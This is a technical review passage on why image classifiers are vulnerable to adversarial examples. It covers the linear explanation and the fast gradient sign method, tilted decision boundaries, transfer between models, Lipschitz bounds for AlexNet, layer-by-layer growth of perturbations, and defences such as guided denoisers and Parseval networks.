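An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can raise a linear model's score the most by adding $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting it from every pixel with a negative one. With $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the limit on each pixel stays the same.

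Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, a classifier whose weights are all 0.05 or −0.05, and a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Each pixel can move the score by only 0.0016. If all the changes are aligned with the weights, the score moves by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8 .$$

If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.05 \times 8/255$, or about 0.09. The aligned change would overcome a margin of 1.8, but the random one would fall far short, even though both change every pixel by the same amount.

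The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 here. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) cites the same square-root law for linear classifiers under the l2 norm. Its own analysis of random noise extends to classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the image, and it reports that modern deep networks meet this condition. This explains how a network can be stable under noise and still fail under attack.

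The linear view also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. The worst perturbation for a linear classifier depends only on its weights, and classifiers that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. In Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), for example, two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s have similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

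### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were close enough for the same attack to work. Near an image, the loss $L$ is approximately

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. Each term in the sum depends on one pixel, so the attacker can maximize the terms separately. The largest value of $g_i\eta_i$ with $|\eta_i| \le \epsilon$ is $\epsilon|g_i|$, and it occurs when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$. The best perturbation under this approximation is therefore

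$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs a single pass of backpropagation for each image, whereas the 2013 attack had to solve a series of optimization problems. It changes a pixel with a tiny derivative by as much as one with a large derivative, because it uses only the derivative's sign.

The table gives the results on test images. Maxout networks are built from units that output the largest of several weighted sums. Confidence is the average probability that the classifier gave to its wrong answers.

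| Classifier | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error (%) | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |

Preprocessing changed the scale of the CIFAR-10 images, so the limit for that dataset is not comparable with the usual 8/255. The method finds the exact worst case for a two-class linear classifier but only an approximate one for a network. A stronger attack could therefore close the gap, so the table does not show that networks are safer than linear classifiers.

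If networks behave almost linearly, they should make the same mistakes as a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The same comparison with a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only to inputs near stored templates, gave 54.3 percent. The group took this as evidence that linear behaviour causes much of the transfer of adversarial examples between models, though not all of it.

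Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout, pretraining and model averaging, all common remedies for overfitting, gave no significant protection against adversarial examples. A penalty on the absolute size of the first layer's weights either kept the network from fitting the training set or had no benefit.

Training on adversarial examples, by contrast, lowered error on both clean and adversarial inputs. In a large maxout network that had overfitted slightly, it cut error on clean test digits from 1.14 percent to about 0.78 percent. The network's error under attack was 17.9 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for the same kind of network without such training. In these experiments, then, adversarial training also reduced overfitting, although methods meant to reduce overfitting hardly made networks less vulnerable.

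Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, attributed adversarial vulnerability to classifiers having too little flexibility instead of too much. They proved that the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers has an upper limit, which depends on how well each type of classifier can tell the classes apart. For linear classifiers, the limit depends on the distance between the average images of the two classes. If the averages are close together, no linear classifier can be robust, even if it is accurate, and more training data or stronger regularization would not help.

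### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity causes them. They noted that a larger image increases both the clean score $w \cdot x$ and the attacker's effect $w \cdot \eta$. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ratio between the two stays constant.

To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at each size. They used a support vector machine, or SVM, which looks for a boundary that leaves a wide gap between the classes. Both versions misclassified 2.7 percent of the digits. Raising the test error to 99 percent required a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so fifty times as many pixels made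 the attack no easier. Enlarging an image adds no information, however, so the experiment does not show what happens when the extra pixels carry weak or unrelated evidence.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image measured 100 by 100 pixels, and its left half was random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and to weight all the pixels on the right equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. The example disproves the claim that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, though not the weaker claim that it can contribute.

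Their remaining objection was that perturbations look different for linear classifiers and deep networks. For linear classifiers on MNIST, the perturbations are visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. For GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they are invisible at normal contrast and look like noise. A linear classifier on MNIST may therefore be a poor model of what goes wrong in a deep network. The objection also weakens the evidence from the most heavily regularized classifier tested in 2013, whose adversarial examples needed the largest changes.

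### How overfitting can tilt a boundary

Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to the angle of the boundary between classes, not to linearity. The boundary has to separate the classes where the images are, but it can tilt to almost any angle in the empty space along directions in which images hardly vary. If it tilts far enough, it lies almost flat against the data, and every image is close to it.

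Suppose that cats cluster around the point (−1, 0) and dogs around (1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a vertical boundary 1 unit from each cluster. A second classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate plus ten times the second. It still labels every cat and dog correctly, because the second coordinate is nearly zero for all real images. But its boundary is only about 0.1 units from each cluster, so an attacker can cross it with a small change, almost all of it in the second coordinate.

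Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt $\theta$ against the boundary of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. Their follow-up, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), gives the average distance from the training images to the boundary as

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|\cos\theta,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the average images of two equally large classes. Images on the wrong side count as negative distances. In the example above, the averages are 2 apart and the tilt is about 84 degrees, which again gives 0.1.

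Tilting the boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one calculation by Tanay and Griffin, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2 percent of the points.

Overfitting returned as an explanation for why training would choose a tilted boundary. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 percent of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. No classifier could do better than 2.5 percent error on new data, because the labels of the noise images were arbitrary. A regularized SVM got 2.2 percent of the training images wrong and tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by about 87 degrees. By the formula above, this tilt cuts the average distance to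 the boundary to about a twentieth. The resulting perturbations were barely perceptible and looked like noise, similar to those for GoogLeNet.

The same thing happened with the 3s and 7s of MNIST. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization, the tilt increased from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularization than that, training error fell towards zero, test error rose, and the boundary tilted further along directions of low variance. Some of the tilt therefore improved accuracy, and the rest came from overfitting. They suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks came from a nonlinear version of the tilt caused by overfitting.

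Their own results pose a difficulty for this idea. When they rescaled the data before training so that every direction had the same variance, the SVM's test error fell to 1.5 percent, slightly lower than that of any SVM trained on the raw pixels. Yet its boundary was tilted by almost 90 degrees, and a perturbation with a norm of around $10^{-18}$ could change its classification. The rescaling had magnified directions in which the images barely vary. Tilt is therefore not a reliable sign of overfitting, because a classifier can be extremely tilted and still do better on new data.

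In 2018, Tanay and Griffin tried the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, training it on MNIST with a weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The higher value lowered test error from 1.6 to 1.2 percent and nearly closed the gap between training and test error. It also made the adversarial perturbations larger and easier for people to interpret. However, they compared the perturbations on only one image of each digit, too few to measure how much robustness improved.

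Weight decay may improve robustness directly, rather than by reducing overfitting. When weights are large, correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the remaining errors. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so every image contributes and training pushes all of them away from the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay helped less in deeper and more nonlinear networks.

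### How the two explanations have held up

Later work confirmed Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for mutually perpendicular directions that each lead to a wrong answer. They found an average of 44 per image for a fully connected MNIST network, of which 25 also worked on a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2.

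Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied ResNets on CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. From each of 100 test images, they searched for the decision boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions and in random combinations of them. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

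Tramèr and colleagues also showed why enlarging a perturbation helps it transfer. Along the attack direction, the boundary of one MNIST network was on average 1.64 away from the image, while the boundaries of two networks were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation that goes a little past the first boundary will usually also cross the second.

The claim that networks share a linear component has held up less well for convolutional networks. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s toward the other class's average and tested classifiers that tell the two digits apart. The same shift, which did not depend on any model, reduced accuracy from 98.2 to 39 percent for a linear classifier, from 99.3 to 43 percent for a fully connected network, and only from 99.9 to 76 percent for a convolutional network.

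Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues added a pattern in two central pixels that a quadratic classifier could use and a linear one could not. Both classifiers remained vulnerable, but adversarial examples made for either one did not transfer to the other. Two models seem to share adversarial examples when they have learned the same patterns, an idea behind the later explanation based on predictive but fragile features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary ones.

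Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens decision boundaries as well as moving them further from the images. Since the more robust networks have straighter boundaries, linearity itself no longer looks like the cause of the vulnerability. The linear explanation is still correct that many small changes, all aligned with the gradient, can add up to more than the margin.

The geometry of the tilted-boundary account has partial support. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared adversarial perturbations with the directions in which the training data vary. As the account predicts, the perturbations mostly avoided the directions of highest variance, but directions of intermediate variance contributed most, not those of lowest variance. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial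 training works by removing the tilt.

There is much less evidence that overfitting causes the tilt. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and their LeNet experiment cannot separate the effect of reduced overfitting from the direct effect of weight decay. In 2026 Paiton and colleagues still listed the relationship between boundary curvature, adversarial directions and overfitting as a subject for future research.

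## How perturbations grow from layer to layer, from 2013

The 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples also tried to explain them by the growth of small perturbations from layer to layer. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could enlarge the difference between two inputs. The product of their eight numbers, about 790,000, is an upper limit on growth through the whole network and doesn't show that perturbations actually grow that much. Later measurements of AlexNet's convolutional layers were more than a thousand times below the corresponding limit.

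### The product bound

Suppose layer $k$ can stretch any difference by at most a factor $L_k$. An input perturbation $r$ then produces a difference of at most $L_1\|r\|$ after the first layer. The second layer receives that difference and can stretch it by at most $L_2$, and so on. For a network $\phi$ with $K$ layers, this gives

$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\| \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K\,\|r\|.$$

For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, followed by a ReLU, the factor comes from two inequalities:

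$$\|\max(0,\,W(x+r)+b)-\max(0,\,Wx+b)\| \le \|Wr\| \le \|W\|\,\|r\|.$$

The first holds because the constants cancel and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The second follows from the definition of the operator norm. A layer's factor is therefore at most the operator norm of its weights.

Szegedy and colleagues assumed that max pooling never increases the difference between two inputs, which is true if the pooling windows do not overlap. AlexNet's windows overlap, so one value can be the largest in up to four of them. A change to that value then appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's l2 norm. AlexNet has three such pooling layers, so a strict bound could be up to eight times larger than the product of the norms. The product also leaves out the factors for the network's normalization layers, which divide activations by a measure of their overall size.

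### The operator norm of a convolution

The matrix equivalent to a convolution is usually too large to work with directly. AlexNet's second convolutional layer turns 96 feature maps of 27 by 27 entries into 256 maps of the same size. The full matrix for this step would have about 13 billion entries, most of them zero.

Szegedy and colleagues avoided the large matrix by using the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a wave that goes in comes out as a wave of the same frequency, with only its height and position changed. Each frequency can therefore be treated separately. By Parseval's formula, the size of a signal equals the combined size of its waves, up to a fixed factor. The largest stretch of any signal is thus the largest stretch at any single frequency:

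$$\|W\| = \max_{\xi}\,\|A(\xi)\|, \qquad A_{dc}(\xi)=\sum_u w_{cd}(u)\,e^{-2\pi i\,u\cdot\xi/N}.$$

Here $w_{cd}$ is the filter that connects input map $c$ to output map $d$, $u$ runs over the positions in the filter, $N$ is the width of the grid, and $\xi$ is the frequency. For AlexNet's second layer, $A(\xi)$ has only 256 rows and 96 columns, and there are 27 × 27 = 729 frequencies to check. The formula treats the grid as if its opposite edges were joined.

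Some convolutions move the filter several pixels at a time. With a stride of 4, groups of 16 input frequencies become indistinguishable in the output, so the matrix for each output frequency needs 16 columns per input map. AlexNet's first layer has this stride, three colour channels and 96 filters, so its matrices are 96 by 48.

### AlexNet's bound of 790,000

The table lists the norms that Szegedy and colleagues obtained, with the running product.

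| Layer | Operator norm | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Every norm is greater than 1, so each layer enlarges differences in at least one direction. Szegedy and colleagues noted that instability could appear as early as the first layer.

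They also warned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. A bound does rule them out if it is small relative to the margin. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the whole list of logits. If an image has a margin of 10, a bound of 790,000 guarantees only that no perturbation with an l2 norm below about 0.000009 can change the answer. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store, one brightness step in one colour value, has a norm of 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than 400 times too large for the guarantee to cover.

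Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing large norms during training, an idea that others later developed into networks built to limit growth.

### Why the bound is loose

The product bound assumes that the largest difference leaving each layer points exactly in the direction the next layer stretches most. This assumption can fail badly, for example with two one-dimensional filters.

The filter [1, −1] subtracts each number's neighbour from it and has an operator norm of 2. The filter [0.5, 0.5] averages neighbouring numbers and has a norm of 1. The product bound for applying one after the other is therefore 2. The table shows what they do to three repeating patterns.

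| Pattern | Factor for [1, −1] | Factor for [0.5, 0.5] | Factor for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter doubles the alternating pattern, but the second averages neighbouring values, which cancel and leave zero. The averaging filter would leave the constant pattern unchanged, but the first filter removes it. Together the filters compute half the difference between two numbers two places apart, so they can't enlarge any input.

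The bound's overestimate compounds with depth. For ten such pairs in a row, the product bound is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, while the true operator norm is still 1.

ReLUs also make the bound looser. If a unit receives −3 and a perturbation can raise this only to −2, the unit outputs zero either way, so the perturbation has no effect there. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) used this to tighten the bound around a particular image. They start with the largest perturbation allowed at the input, work out which units it could switch on, and pass the resulting limit to the next layer. A unit whose input could rise from −1 to 1 has a local factor of 0.5, because its output would rise by 1 while its input rises by 2. A unit that is already on has a factor of 1.

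The resulting guarantees for AlexNet and VGG-16, though still conservative, are orders of magnitude better than those from the ordinary product bound. Avant and Morgansen proved that local constants can be multiplied in the same way as global ones. This keeps the calculation manageable for large networks, but mismatched directions remain a problem. The two filters above, for example, contain no ReLUs, so local constants would still give a bound of 2.

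### Measured growth in AlexNet

Multiplying the layers' matrices first and then taking the norm of the product avoids the mismatch. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) did this for the convolutional part of AlexNet in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they removed the matrix rows and columns belonging to units that the ReLUs or pooling had switched off. The remaining entries define the linear function that the network computes very close to that photograph, and the operator norm of this function is the local Lipschitz constant there.

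They also sampled a million random pairs of photographs and, for each pair, divided the distance between the network's outputs by the distance between the photographs. The three approaches gave very different results.

| Quantity for AlexNet's convolutional layers | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the five operator norms | 2,510 |
| Largest local constant over 500 photographs | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio over a million random pairs | 0.0073 |

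The local constant is about 1,700 times smaller than the product bound. Zou and colleagues suggested that a layer may stretch differences most in a direction that the previous layer cannot produce, as with the two filters, and that ReLUs and max pooling tend to shrink differences. When they removed the ReLUs, the largest ratio between random pairs rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's product bound was 9.67 trillion, so the bound was even less informative for the deeper network.

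The second gap, between 1.44 and 0.0073, has a different cause. Two random photographs are far apart and differ in an arbitrary direction. The local constant describes tiny changes in the most sensitive direction, which varies from one photograph to the next. Zou and colleagues moved away from an image in its most sensitive direction and found that the ratio of output change to input change fell as the step grew.

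The researchers moved each of 50 photographs along the most sensitive direction until AlexNet's classification changed. This took perturbations with an l2 norm of around 1,000 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 1 percent of the size of the image. At that distance, the ratio was far below the local constant, but the perturbations still worked better than most of 1,000 random ones of the same length. The direction of greatest local growth is therefore useful to an attacker, even though growth falls below its maximum rate before the image is misclassified.

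The 2018 bound of 2,510 is not directly comparable with the 2013 figure of 790,000 because it leaves out the three fully connected layers, which contribute a factor of about 50 to the earlier figure. The five convolutional norms from 2013 multiply to about 15,900. Zou and colleagues also used a different trained copy of AlexNet, without normalization layers. Its norms were 0.26, 6.78, 6.54, 13.39 and 16.09. The first is much smaller than in 2013, and the last two are larger.

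The first layer's norm also depends on the units for brightness. Zou and colleagues' network takes pixel values from 0 to 255. If it took values from 0 to 1, its first-layer weights would have to be 255 times larger to produce the same outputs, and the largest local constant would be about 367 instead of 1.44. So 1.44 does not mean that AlexNet barely enlarges perturbations. The ratios between the three measurements are more meaningful, since a change of units affects all three equally.

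### The error amplification effect

In 2017, Liao and colleagues introduced a relative measure of growth that avoids this problem of units. They developed it while trying to explain a result with denoisers, networks that remove adversarial perturbations from an image before it reaches a classifier. The denoiser that cleaned images best gave hardly any protection.

They compared two designs. The first, an autoencoder, compresses the image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, losing fine detail. The second, a U-net, has side connections that carry detail past the narrow part, and it predicts the perturbation so that the program can subtract it. They trained both to make the denoised image match the clean one pixel by pixel, using 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 ImageNet photographs.

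The table gives results for attacks on Inception v3 that changed each pixel by up to 4 or 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Pixel error is the remaining distance from the clean image, and accuracy is in percent.

| Denoiser | Pixel error, limit 4 | Accuracy, limit 4 | Pixel error, limit 16 | Accuracy, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5 | 0.0437 | 14.4 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4 | 0.0360 | 36.7 |
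| U-net | 0.0140 | 20.0 | 0.0164 | 13.8 |

Under the stronger attack, the U-net removed more than 60 percent of the pixel error, but accuracy stayed at about 14 percent. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net, yet accuracy was much higher. Under the weaker attack, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error while raising accuracy from 14.5 to 51.4 percent.

A likely explanation is that most of the autoencoder's error came from lost detail, not from the attack, since its pixel error was also 0.0360 on clean images. Blurring an image produces a large error, but not one aimed at the classifier's weak points. Even so, the autoencoder reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.7 to 58.3 percent.

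Liao and colleagues attributed the U-net's failure to the error amplification effect. In images the U-net had denoised, the relative change started small and grew through the layers until it was close to that of an undefended adversarial image.

Their remedy was to train the denoiser on the classifier's internal response instead of on pixels. It minimized

$$\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the denoised image, $x$ the clean one, and $f_l$ the activations at a late layer $l$. The weights of the classifier stayed fixed. With the logits as the chosen layer, accuracy under the stronger attack rose to 69.2 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell by only half a point. A version trained on the last convolutional layer reached 67.4 percent.

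This guided denoiser also worked in settings it had not been trained for. After training on 750 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3 to 65.7 percent. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet under attack from 38.4 to 71.7 percent. In a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, an entry based on the same idea came first among 107 teams.

The denoised images had more pixel error than the adversarial images they came from, yet they changed the logits almost as little as random noise did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removed part of the attack and added a perturbation of its own that pushed the classifier back toward the right answer. This is good evidence that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size at the pixels.

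Liao and colleagues' defence is weaker evidence that controlling the growth of perturbations makes a network robust. The attacks they called white-box targeted the classifier without its denoiser, as they acknowledged in a footnote. Athalye and Carlini showed in 2018 that the defence offered little protection against an attacker who took the denoiser into account. The classifier had not changed, so it could still amplify perturbations as before. The denoiser had learned to counter the perturbations that familiar attacks produce, but an attacker could still find others.

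### Where the growth occurs

Liao and colleagues found that the relative change grew gradually from layer to layer in one network. Later studies found more abrupt growth but disagree about where it occurs.

In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) compared five networks: VGG-19, ResNet V2-50, Inception-ResNet V2, DenseNet-201 and SENet-154. All had fitted more than 99 percent of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They generated the attacks with a separate ResNet-18. For 1,000 training images, they measured the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked activations, divided by the number of activations. This distance stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final fully connected layer, with the largest jump in VGG-19.

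Part of that jump may come from the measure. If every activation changes by the same amount $d$, the Euclidean distance over $n$ activations is $d\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $n$ gives $d/\sqrt{n}$. A layer with 200 outputs, one for each TinyImageNet class, would then score about 22 times higher than a layer with 100,000.

Their other measure, cosine distance, depends only on the angle between the clean and attacked activations, and it gave nearly the opposite result. The angle grew through the convolutional layers in three of the networks and went up and down in the other two. At the last layer it fell almost to zero, except in ResNet V2-50.

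Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the fully connected layer caused the jump. They replaced this layer in DenseNet-201 with a convolution covering the whole feature map, and the distances hardly changed. This makes sense, because a filter that covers its entire input computes the same kind of weighted sum as a fully connected layer. The jump seems to come from the step that produces class scores, whether that step is a fully connected layer or a convolution.

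*A Few Large Shifts* compares each stage of a network with the one before it. For stage $k$, let $d_k$ be the average squared change per activation. The growth at the next transition is

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The benign reference for each transition is the average growth under random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, plus three standard deviations. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5 percent of attacked images exceeded the reference at one transition or more, compared with 3.6 percent of benignly altered ones. The location of the largest growth varied.

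| Dataset | Networks | Usual location of the largest growth | Attacked images above the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and 34, VGG-11 and 13 | Last features to logits | 90–98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 and 34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 83–84 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 and 13 | Fourth to fifth convolutional stage | 82–84 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 and 34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 85–86 |
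| ImageNet | VGG-11 and 13 | Pixels to first convolutional stage | 82–84 |

The CIFAR-10 results match Yoon and colleagues' finding that growth is greatest at the logits. On the other datasets, growth was usually greatest at a convolutional stage, and in the VGG networks on ImageNet it was greatest at the first one.

For attacked images, the largest $A_k$ averaged 70 percent of the sum of all the $A_k$. That figure somewhat overstates how concentrated the growth is, because growth factors multiply rather than add. If four transitions have factors of 16, 2, 2 and 2, the first accounts for 73 percent of the sum but only four of the seven doublings.

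The benign reference is also flawed because a crop or a flip changes an image far more than an attack does, and Zou and colleagues found that the ratio of output change to input change falls as the input change grows. Attacked images may therefore have higher ratios than the reference partly because their perturbations are small, not only because an attacker chose the direction. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a fairer comparison than a reference that pools all three alterations.

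Almost all images attacked with PGD exceeded the reference, but only about 80 percent of those attacked with AutoAttack did. AutoAttack makes ordinary networks misclassify nearly every image, so many of its attacks probably succeeded without unusual growth at any single transition.

### Rounding errors and depth

If layers amplified every error, a deeper network should be more sensitive to small random errors too. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* tests this by simulating rounding errors. It adds independent random noise to the weights and activations throughout a network, in proportion to their typical size, and measures the relative change in the network's predictions.

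Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up. If each of $D$ layers contributes equally, the total effect grows with $\sqrt{D}$, and a network with 16 layers would be twice as sensitive as one with 4. With a norm of 2 per layer, the product bound would rise from 16 to 65,536 over the same increase in depth.

In plain fully connected networks, sensitivity grew as depth to the power 0.55, close to the square-root law. In trained plain convolutional networks with 4 to 16 layers, the exponent was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The highest exponent among seven convolutional designs was 0.16, meaning that doubling the depth raised sensitivity by about 12 percent. Deeper networks have more places for noise to enter, so sensitivity that stays flat with depth implies that training had made the convolutional networks dampen typical errors slightly.

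This doesn't rule out strong growth of adversarial perturbations, because an attacker can choose an unusual direction. For example, a layer with 100 inputs might triple differences in one direction and halve them in the other 99. Random noise, which spreads over all the directions, would shrink on average to about 58 percent of its size, but a perturbation in the one sensitive direction would triple. The same layer can therefore dampen rounding errors and amplify an attack. The result still counts against the broader idea that depth alone makes convolutional networks amplify any small error.

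### Whether growth is the cause

Adversarial perturbations clearly grow more than random noise. This is weak evidence that growth causes the vulnerability, because a successful attack has to change which logit is largest, while random noise does not. For example, if the logits are 5.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, changing the prediction to dog requires moving the logits by an l2 distance of at least $1.8/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.27, however the network works inside.

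Croce and Hein's point about rescaled logits also applies to the product bound. Multiplying the weights and constants of AlexNet's last layer by ten would raise its bound from 790,000 to 7.9 million, but it would also make every margin ten times larger, so the network would be exactly as vulnerable as before.

A similar trick can move growth between layers. In a plain stack of layers with ReLUs, multiplying one layer's weights and constants by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves everything after the second layer the same, because a ReLU passes the factor of ten through unchanged. But the absolute size of the perturbation between the two layers becomes ten times larger. A peak in a graph of absolute growth may therefore reflect how training happened to distribute the scale of the weights. This affects the distances that Yoon and colleagues measured and the location of the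 largest $A_k$, but not the comparison with a benign reference, because the benign changes grow by the same factor.

Dividing by the clean activations, as Liao and colleagues did, also corrects for the factor of ten, but relative measures can mislead in another way. Adding 100 to every logit changes no decision, yet it makes any perturbation look small relative to the clean logits. *Depth Laws* found this in two small language models, where most of the logit vector moved along the direction in which all logits change equally. It therefore measures changes in the predicted probabilities instead.

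An experiment by Yoon and colleagues comes close to testing the rescaling argument in practice. They retrained DenseNet-201 with an extra step after the last layer that left positive scores alone and multiplied negative ones by 0.25. This step cannot change which score is highest. The measured growth (the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked outputs) fell, but robustness did not improve. Accuracy under their strongest iterative attack was 38.3 percent, compared with 38.9 percent before.

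Vulnerability depends on how fast the margin changes relative to its size. Every adversarial example requires growth in this sense, even for a linear classifier, but this is only another way of saying that a small change in the image reversed the decision.

Measurements offer limited support for the common explanation that vulnerability comes from errors building up over many layers. In attacked images, the perturbation often grows mainly at one or two transitions between layers, and random errors do not generally grow with depth in trained convolutional networks. Random networks with bounded layer norms can also be vulnerable.

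Attackers can also adapt to a defence that looks for unusual changes between layers. *A Few Large Shifts* includes a detector that checks whether a network's intermediate activations are consistent with its later ones and whether its output is stable. With the detector set to flag 5 percent of clean images, an attack designed to evade it fooled both the classifier and the detector on 77 to 79 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had originally classified correctly. The attack was harder because, for most of those images, changes that increased the classification error also tended to make the layers less consistent. The detector does not measure growth directly, so a more decisive test is to limit how much every layer can amplify perturbations while keeping the margins large.

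## Limiting the amplification of each layer, from 2017

If networks make mistakes because their layers amplify perturbations, a network whose layers cannot amplify them should be hard to attack. Researchers have been building such networks since 2017. The best of them provide a proof for each image that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. But the proof depends on the margin as well as the layers, and penalizing the layers' norms without keeping the margin large has improved robustness little.

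### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion of penalizing large norms into a training method. They wanted every hidden layer to have an operator norm of about 1. Computing the norms after every training step would have been too slow, so they pushed the rows of each weight matrix $W$ towards being perpendicular and of length 1. After each ordinary training step, they applied a second update:

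$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W.$$

The matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and the largest is the operator norm. The update changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s - \beta s^3$, which brings it closer to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value of 1.5 falls to 1.31 and a value of 0.5 rises to 0.54. Cisse and colleagues used a $\beta$ of only 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, but they repeated the update throughout training.

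Convolutions and residual connections needed extra steps to limit amplification. A 3-by-3 filter uses each input value up to nine times, which can triple the l2 norm of a difference, so the output has to be divided by 3. Residual networks add a block's input to its output, and if both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. Ten such blocks could amplify a difference by a factor of 1,024. Parseval networks take a weighted average instead of a sum, which keeps the constant at 1.

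The table gives accuracy in percent for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, and its size is the perturbation's l2 norm as a share of the image's.

| Network | Clean | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
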